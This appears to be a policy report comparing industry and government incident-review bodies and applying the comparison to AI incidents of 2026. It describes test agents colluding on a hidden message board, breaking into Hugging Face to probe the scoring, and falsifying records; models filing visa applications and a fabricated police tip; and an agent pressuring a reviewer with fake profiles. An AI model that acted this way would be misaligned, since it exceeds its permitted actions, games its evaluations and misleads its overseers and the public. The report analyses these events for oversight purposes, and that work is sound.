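GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections at that time. Earlier, though, the NRC had cut its special inspections of plant management from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar and more thorough work.

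Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan to reduce inspections. Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may well be right, but if utilities take INPO seriously partly because the NRC is watching, reducing NRC inspections could make INPO less effective.

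The evidence that INPO works is encouraging but weak. American reactors have had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979 and now run at more than 93% of capacity. Modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 also linked INPO to fewer unplanned shutdowns. However, every nuclear utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as the chemical studies did, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. There have also been serious lapses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

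### NASA's reporting system: a neutral body in the middle

Aviation's confidential reporting system came out of a failure to pass on a warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier, and United had told its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

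The FAA agreed to pay for a national system for such warnings, and NASA agreed to run it. The system began operating in April 1976, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. NASA removes the names from each report, analyses it, and passes warnings to whoever can act on them.

The immunity is narrower than people often assume. Under the conditions that NASA (2021) sets out, a pilot must report within 10 days and must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA then waives the penalty for an accidental violation, though it can still record that the violation happened. Separately, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. A pilot who crashes gets no protection by writing to NASA. (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) credits the limited immunity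 to the NTSB, which has no power to fine pilots in the first place.)

Much of the expertise comes from the industry. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the analysts have more than 175,000 combined hours of flying experience in over 90 types of aircraft. Experienced aviators read the reports, as supporters of practitioner-led review would want, but no airline chooses which reports the analysts receive.

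The system is popular. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, puts the number of reports at 100,000 a year in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The number of accidents these reports prevent is much harder to estimate. They are useful for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common those hazards are, because aviation workers choose whether to report. If reports about one airport double, the airport may have become more dangerous, or pilots may only have heard that the FAA is watching it. A reference page, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against treating the database as statistically valid.

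NASA also can't force anyone to fix a problem or hand over a missing document. This matters less than it would for a body that investigates disasters, because the system exists to collect early warnings, and others investigate accidents.

### The NTSB: companies help but do not write the conclusions

Each year the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks into roughly 2,000 accidents and incidents involving aircraft, and another 500 or so accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. With around 400 employees, it could not have an expert on every engine and braking system, so it borrows experts from outside. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the board can name a company or organisation as a "party" to an investigation if it has useful expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration is automatically a party to aviation cases, and the NTSB chooses all the others.

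When an airliner crashes after an engine fails, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union may each send technical staff to examine the wreckage together under an NTSB investigator. If the engine maker's expert says that a cracked blade must have broken on impact, the airline's expert can disagree on the spot. The NTSB keeps out lawyers and insurers, whose job would be to prepare for a lawsuit.

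Once the facts are gathered, the NTSB does the analysis alone (NTSB, 2024). Its five members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. Companies may submit their own analysis to the public file, and the board deliberates in public, according to slides on the National Academies website. A manufacturer can therefore argue that the pilots were to blame, but anyone can read the argument and see whether the board accepted it.

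The board can also investigate without a company that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California, in which the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system had been on, because Tesla had released information the board had not yet checked. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. The board still had its subpoena powers, and it finished the investigation.

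The NTSB had more trouble getting Tesla to act. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, it asked six carmakers to restrict where drivers could use driver-assistance systems and to monitor drivers' attention better. Five replied, but Tesla had still not formally answered when the board discussed the California crash in February 2020, and the board could only say so publicly. In December 2023, after a separate investigation by the road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Good findings can go unused for years until an agency with power over the product takes up the problem.

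Borrowing industry experts carries a risk of bias even when they don't write the report. A manufacturer's engineer can mislead an investigation without lying, by leaving out a test that nobody else knows about. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted concerns that companies lobbied NTSB officials over the wording of findings, and that the board relied heavily on people with a stake in the outcome to gather and analyse data. Some experts wanted the board to make more use of government laboratories and universities.

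The NTSB is also stretched. InvestigateTV's *Fly By* found that the board left the on-scene work to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal crashes in recent years. The FAA has a conflict of interest in this work if its own decisions contributed to the crash, as they did with the 737 MAX.

Flying on American airlines has become far safer since the NTSB was founded, but engines, training and cockpit warning systems also improved, partly because of its recommendations and partly for other reasons. As with INPO, there is no way to compare this record with what would have happened without the board. The stronger argument for the NTSB is its openness, because readers who doubt a conclusion can check the evidence.

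### The Cyber Safety Review Board: a panel of volunteers

Cybersecurity researchers had asked for years for a board like the NTSB to investigate cyber incidents. In May 2021 President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, and it started work in early 2022. It had 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from industry. An official from the Department of Homeland Security chaired it, and a Google security executive was vice chair.

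The board had much less power and money than the NTSB. A president cannot grant subpoena power or allocate money without Congress, so the board depended on companies to cooperate. ProPublica reported that it had no full-time staff or dedicated funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* reports that it had about five staff and $2.8 million, compared with $153 million for the NTSB. The accounts differ perhaps because the department was lending the board its staff and money.

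The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best work was its 2024 report on Microsoft. Chinese state hackers had broken into the company's email service in the summer of 2023 and read the messages of senior American officials. The board found that the break-in was preventable, blamed a "cascade" of errors by Microsoft, and called the company's security culture inadequate (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Microsoft promised to carry out all the board's recommendations. The board criticised one of the most powerful companies in the industry even though its members included industry executives and it had no power to demand documents.

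Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nevertheless complained to Congress that the board included Microsoft's competitors, although three of the seven industry members, including the vice chair from Google, had stepped aside from the case. The rules required members to step aside if a review examined products made by their employers or their employers' competitors. This rule was right, but it removed some of the people who knew most about the subject. Smith also warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had, and the board would have had no recourse if they did.

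The board never investigated SolarWinds, a Russian operation that used a software supplier to get into federal agencies, although Biden had ordered it to start there. The department said others had already studied the attack closely, and it instead had the board review a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Senator Ron Wyden suspected another reason, that a proper review would have exposed the government's own negligence.

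ProPublica later found that Microsoft had known about a flaw the SolarWinds hackers used and hadn't fixed it. Some experts think an early review could have changed Microsoft's practices in time to prevent the Chinese break-in. The department disagreed, saying the two attacks were quite different, and the dispute can't be settled now. But government officials decided against that review, so industry bias doesn't explain the decision. A board that can't choose its own cases is weak whether its members come from industry or government.

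In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drafted legislation to give the Cyber Safety Review Board a permanent staff, its own funding and limited subpoena power, but nobody introduced it in Congress. DHS therefore needed only a short memo to dismiss the board's members in January 2025. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the memo's stated reason, "eliminating the misuse of resources". The bill for a joint cyber and AI board that DiMolfetta reported in November 2026 would at least give a successor a basis in law.

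### What the more successful schemes share

Barach and Small compared reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries in a 2000 *BMJ* paper. They recommended confidentiality, as much immunity as practicable, independent collection of reports, analysis by expert peers, and quick feedback to the people who report. NASA's system has all of these features. They are meant to get people to report, though, and the five schemes suggest that they are not enough to get companies to act.

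INPO was backed by an insurer and a regulator. From their comparison of INPO with Responsible Care, King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". These outsiders have to be independent, so that they don't use penalties against a rival, and they have to know enough to judge a company's performance. This is a problem for the argument that industry should lead because governments lack competence, since the best example of industry-led review had a technically competent regulator behind it, with inspectors based at the plants. When a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

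The schemes with better reputations also don't depend on companies choosing to reveal that something has happened. Nuclear plants must report significant events to the NRC, and aircraft crashes are hard to hide, so reviewers can concentrate on getting an honest explanation. These schemes also have permanent staff, which the Cyber Safety Review Board mostly lacked.

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and the industries differ in many other ways. Only the chemical studies have a real comparison group. Their results don't show that self-regulation fails in general, because no programme with an insurer and regulator like INPO's has been tested in the same way.

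### Would the same methods suit AI?

SAFE currently looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, because it has no regulator or insurer backing it. Unlike Responsible Care, it plans to review particular incidents, and some of its members have been victims of other companies' agents, which gives them a reason to press for answers. But a developer that ignored its recommendations would lose little. Insurers could change that without waiting for Congress by asking to see incident reviews before they cover a company for damage done by its agents.

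The small number of leading AI developers should help, because six chief executives can put pressure on one another more easily than 160 chemical companies could. King and Lenox list a small number of companies among the reasons INPO may have worked. But having so few companies also makes confidentiality difficult. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could still have written it. If a report describes an agent escaping from a very large training cluster, readers can narrow the company down to a handful and may guess the team.

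They also make it hard to find reviewers. Under the Cyber Safety Review Board's rule about competitors, nobody from Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI could sit on a panel reviewing an OpenAI incident. The remaining reviewers would come from universities, government testers and companies in other lines of work. They might make a good panel, but the AI industry would not be reviewing itself.

Competition is an even bigger difference. When utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so engineers could show visitors how their plants worked without revealing anything of commercial value. An AI developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. OpenAI may be unwilling to let an Anthropic engineer inspect them for two weeks, or to lend a good researcher to INPO's equivalent for two years. INPO says that sharing has survived in places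 where utilities now compete, but by then the habit was decades old and the insurer still expected it. AI companies would have to start sharing while already competing. A better model might be the NTSB's, in which a neutral investigator decides which facts the other parties need to see.

AI developers are also less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear utilities were. After Three Mile Island, every utility feared that another accident would end the whole industry, and each would have had to help pay for it. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the developer's rivals might face stricter laws, but they might also win its customers. A shared reputation isn't enough by itself to make an industry safer. Chemical companies had one after Bhopal, but as King and Lenox point out, an association can protect a reputation by changing how people see the industry instead of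 what it does.

Any voluntary scheme has to persuade newcomers to join, and INPO now faces that challenge. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and most are years from producing electricity. One adviser questioned whether a system built around large reactors suited small ones. AI has many more newcomers, some in other countries, and a company that has never had a serious incident will find it easy to believe that the rules are meant for other companies.

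It is also less clear who counts as a peer in AI than in nuclear power. INPO's members run similar machines, so a faulty valve at one plant is a useful warning to the next. AI incidents are far more varied. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) mentions a patrol robot that drove homeless people away and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. It also notes that AI incident databases span many industries but lack the investigators that aviation has. Security engineers who reviewed one agent's break-in could learn something about the next break-in, but little about the robot or the chatbot.

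Finally, reactors change more slowly than AI systems. An INPO team can visit a plant every two years and find it much the same, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Since 2014, INPO staff have also monitored each plant's performance data between visits and intervened when they saw signs of decline. Such monitoring would suit AI better than periodic inspection, but developers would have to keep sending incident data and system logs to an organisation they trusted. In nuclear power that organisation is INPO, which the utilities own and created only after a meltdown.

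## Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026, and what did the rules require?

AI has no equivalent of INPO or the NTSB, so when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided who would investigate. The company had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents went beyond the test and attacked Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July.

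OpenAI ran its own inquiry and also let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's technical report came out the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The outsiders had not seen that report beforehand, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking it.

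### The terms of the inquiry

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

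On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The rest, which they received on the third visit, changed their understanding of some basic facts. For example, they learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought.

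OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own inquiry and planned fixes were. It also left out three topics that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover: whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

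OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the inquiry and say whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI did remove some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

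About 95% of the agents involved ran on that model, an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The investigators could not query it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the agents with different instructions to see which instructions mattered.

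### An AI system read most of the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was 3 million, a person reading at a normal speed would need about 150 hours for one transcript and roughly a hundred years of full-time work for all of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment for the work.

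GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up the other 5% or so of the agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it an innocent description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

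Other mistakes were more ordinary. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysis alone came to more than a thousand pages. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

### What the outsiders added

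In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They assigned work to one another and persuaded some agents to sacrifice their own tasks to get information for the others. Most recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway.

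The investigators also questioned whether the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. The finding is useful to anyone who designs tests, but it also suits OpenAI because it puts some of the blame on the benchmark.

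At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scoring program. This is only partly reassuring, because human investigators rely on the same records. Reviewers of the next such incident will have to confirm that the logs are genuine before drawing conclusions from them.

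### How independent was it?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. He wanted to know what the company knew and when. OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators' 18-day window left out both. Harsher critics deny that the report was independent, since OpenAI chose the dates, could redact the text and can decide whether to invite METR again.

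The investigators concede that they knew they risked discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and think the inquiry set a strong precedent. They also say OpenAI answered questions openly and gave them more data when they asked.

The evidence fits both views. The report's account of the agents is probably sound for the week it covers in detail. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also published much that was embarrassing to OpenAI. But a reader can't use the report to judge whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that.

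METR itself had said that a full investigation should go further. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the causes, which could take weeks or months. METR saw a narrower first inquiry as a way to give the public basic facts sooner. That is a good reason to start with one, provided that somebody then does the full investigation.

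### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

In other cases, the developer has so far been the main investigator. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August, members of Congress wrote to ask the company, among other things, whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, had noticed anything odd before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. They later complained that Anthropic had not answered that question. In their follow-up letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they welcomed Anthropic's commitment to work with METR on an independent review.

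Anthropic disclosed more incidents on Friday, 9 October, including the 20 visa applications, which it had reported to the State Department the day before. One application dated from May and 19 from August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department learned of the May application more than four months after the model submitted it.

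ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes another of these incidents, with more exact dates. Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

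The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police, whose system had treated the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable.

Detection took almost 90% of those 81 days. If a law had required Anthropic to tell the police within 72 hours of discovery, they would have known by 1 October, six days earlier than they did. To speed up detection, someone would have had to make Anthropic monitor what its models were submitting to other people's websites. A weekly check of a list of outgoing form submissions might have been enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that the company had since changed how it runs evaluations.

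Other companies were slow to disclose problems even after finding them. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI has apologised for waiting to finish its internal investigation before telling the Australian government about the June breach.

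### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, another law firm.

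On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
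- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

Nobody was killed or hurt, and there was no catastrophe, so only the deception category could have applied. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records. With that evidence, a state lawyer could argue that ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests did not apply. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the company, and that their deception did not raise the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would probably win, but the state can hardly judge such a question well unless someone has to send it the evidence.

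Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the earlier wording, a loss of control that injured nobody might have qualified. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual third-party audits. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an obvious interest in being right. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

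The Office of Emergency Services fairly replies that the law was never supposed to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A state office that received thousands of trivial reports might miss the important one. But the break-in at Hugging Face was not trivial, and the state treated it as serious in another way. Its attorney general opened an investigation, and California sued OpenAI in November.

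### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Fischer and Presta point out that both laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. If the two laws had been in force in July, OpenAI probably still would not have had to report.

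New York will have a dedicated office, called DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, doubt that it will learn of enough incidents. The law applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train, but the danger from an agent also depends on how freely it can act and which tools it has. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the developer may never learn that anything went wrong. Matias and Zhang want the companies that deploy agents to report incidents too. They also want the state to make reporting cheaper, because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

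### What the EU received and may demand

The EU got more information than California did. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. It also reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The public had learned of the wiki from Reuters, and a Commission spokesman would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly.

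OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. A developer could have declined to report and contested the requirement in court.

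After judging OpenAI's account insufficient, the AI Office opened an investigation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. Those powers include questioning a company's staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The Office can also fine a developer for supplying incomplete or misleading information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. Wijk and colleagues could not impose fines. If they had noticed an OpenAI employee misleading them, they could only have said so in their report.

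### Washington asks for reports

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report an incident of this kind. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, two federal officials were still outlining the basic issues in slides called *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The slides cite the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for more federal capacity to respond to AI incidents.

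On 9 October, soon after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues observe that the task force did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face. The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, which is a weak basis for an obligation on every AI company.

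The force then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on the start of its work on 16 October. That same day, federal agencies published detailed but voluntary guidance on incidents. A company that read both documents could reasonably have concluded that it had to report incidents but would face no specific consequence if it didn't.

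The guidance is better than its legal status suggests. The federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI.) The document sets out ten practices, from limiting what AI agents can access to notifying the government and the public. It also advises companies to run drills, give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, and work with independent auditors and evaluators.

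The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent breaches its operator's rules or safeguards by doing something significant that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to do. An agent that steals files on its own initiative has caused a control incident, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, but if a criminal tricked it into stealing them, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This definition is progress, because in July 2025 Wei and Heim had found no agreed definition of an AI incident.

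A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. "Near miss" is usually defined by harm instead, and the visa applications seem to have harmed nobody, so most safety engineers would call them a near miss. Under the guidance they look like a full incident, because the model left its practice form for a real one. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had not forbidden form submissions, but the definition also covers implicit policies, and inventing evidence in a murder case presumably violates one.

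| Rule | What a company reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | In force |
| White House statement | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | No stated penalty |
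| Federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | – | Voluntary |

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September, before the Anthropic disclosures and the federal guidance. An earlier proposal, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), had called for compulsory reporting of national-security incidents after a developer deploys a model. The worst known incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and GovAI would extend the duty to cover it. Each of its recommendations addresses a gap that the year's incidents exposed:

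| Recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California mostly waits for somebody to get hurt |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were under test, and OpenAI's main model was never meant for release |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose the dates and could refuse questions |
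| Make it easier to trace an agent | Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had sent the tip |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had small gaps and lacked exact times for each action |
| Pilot safe harbours | A candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it |
| Require plans for fixes, check them, and share the lessons | The investigators could not assess OpenAI's fixes, and EU law does not require companies to share lessons routinely |

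The third recommendation would have changed the Hugging Face inquiry most. It does not specify who would choose the investigators, which matters as much here as it did for Gujarat's auditors. Someone would also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate. If the developer decides, it can avoid an investigation by judging its own failure minor.

Tracing agents would help shorten the delay that reporting deadlines can't shorten. If agents had to identify themselves when they submitted a form, the police could have seen on 18 July that the tip came from a model and called Anthropic the next morning. An agent that had already gone beyond its instructions might not identify itself, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't concealing its identity, so a label that Anthropic's software added automatically would probably have worked.

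The White House has begun to act on the sixth recommendation. In November, the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But federal agencies can promise leniency only on their own behalf. Hoefer notes that plaintiffs and prosecutors could also use such reports. A company that expects a state lawsuit will still have its lawyers review the report before submitting it.

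### Could a government team have done this?

The Hugging Face inquiry was small. Three people spent six days on site, and the $400,000 computing bill equals 4% of CAISI's yearly budget. AISI has more money and more testers, and could easily have afforded it.

AISI has also shown it can do this kind of work. On 4 August it published findings on agents that had acted against real people during its own cyber tests. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person who reviewed changes, according to a House oversight letter. AISI said it had never before seen deception this severe aimed at a real person without prompting, according to KRDO, a local broadcaster. This review was hardly independent either, because AISI was investigating its own mistake, but it did not have to ask a company for the logs.

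Nobody in the American government had that advantage with OpenAI. Members of Congress asked the company for important records, with little success, according to Mission Local. Many of the remaining questions can be answered without knowledge of machine learning. An investigator who wants to know what OpenAI's managers knew in May needs their emails and the right to interview them. The same is true of a question Anthropic left unanswered, which is who was supposed to read the network logs.

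Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, goes further and argues that the companies' test environments had faults that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. If so, experienced security inspectors could have found many of them before the agents did. The inspectors would have had more trouble explaining why hundreds of agents cooperated, or why some sacrificed their own tasks. To explain this, an agency needs people who understand how models learn, and probably access to the training records and the model itself. It would also need to avoid relying on a model that had taken part in the attack. An agency with its own computers could use several models from different developers and compare their answers.

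The legal power to demand evidence was therefore even scarcer than skill. An agency with that power could have hired Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, much as the NTSB borrows engineers from industry. The three could not acquire the power themselves, and it would have let them ask about the weeks before 26 June and after 13 July. The EU AI Office comes closest to having both skill and power, because the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. But the Act mostly covers models that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the attack.

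## Does compliance without audit shift responsibility onto staff?

Members of Congress asked who was supposed to read Anthropic's network logs. The answer might be that a manager gave nobody enough time for the job, or it might be the name of an engineer who missed something on a busy day. People who think compliance without audit shifts responsibility onto staff expect the engineer to take the blame.

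### How blame could move down

Their argument has three steps:

1. A rule requires a safeguard, and no outsider tests whether the safeguard works.
2. The company shows that it has complied by writing down somebody's name, as the person who oversees the system or signs for it.
3. After a failure, investigators find the name, find something that person did wrong, and stop looking.

Suppose the retailer with the hiring tool had kept reading rejected applications but given the whole job to one recruiter. If the tool rejects 1,000 people a day and she works for eight hours without a break, she has less than 29 seconds for each. Anyone who sat beside her for an hour would see that she can't do the job properly. If nobody does, the retailer can keep describing her as a safeguard, and when the applicants sue, its records will show that she approved every rejection.

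Nobody seems to have compared how audited and unaudited companies treat their staff after similar failures, which researchers would need to do to prove that a lack of audits causes staff to be blamed. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, and the well-known ones are those where someone was treated unjustly.

The danger also depends on a person's job. Operators such as the recruiter use the system every day and are often the last people who could have stopped a bad decision, but they know little about how the software works. Engineers know more and can change more, so they sometimes deserve more of the blame. Their emails and code also leave a record. In October 2015 Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that "a couple of software engineers" were behind the software that let its diesel cars cheat emissions tests. An American judge sent an engineer to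 prison, but prosecutors later charged the former chief executive too.

Compliance officers seldom work on the system, but they sign statements about it. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, arguing that he could have cut off outlets that showed signs of helping fraudsters and didn't. He settled for $250,000 in 2017. A compliance officer who signs for the hiring tool but can't delay an update is worse off, because she has accepted responsibility for something she can't change.

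### Moral crumple zones

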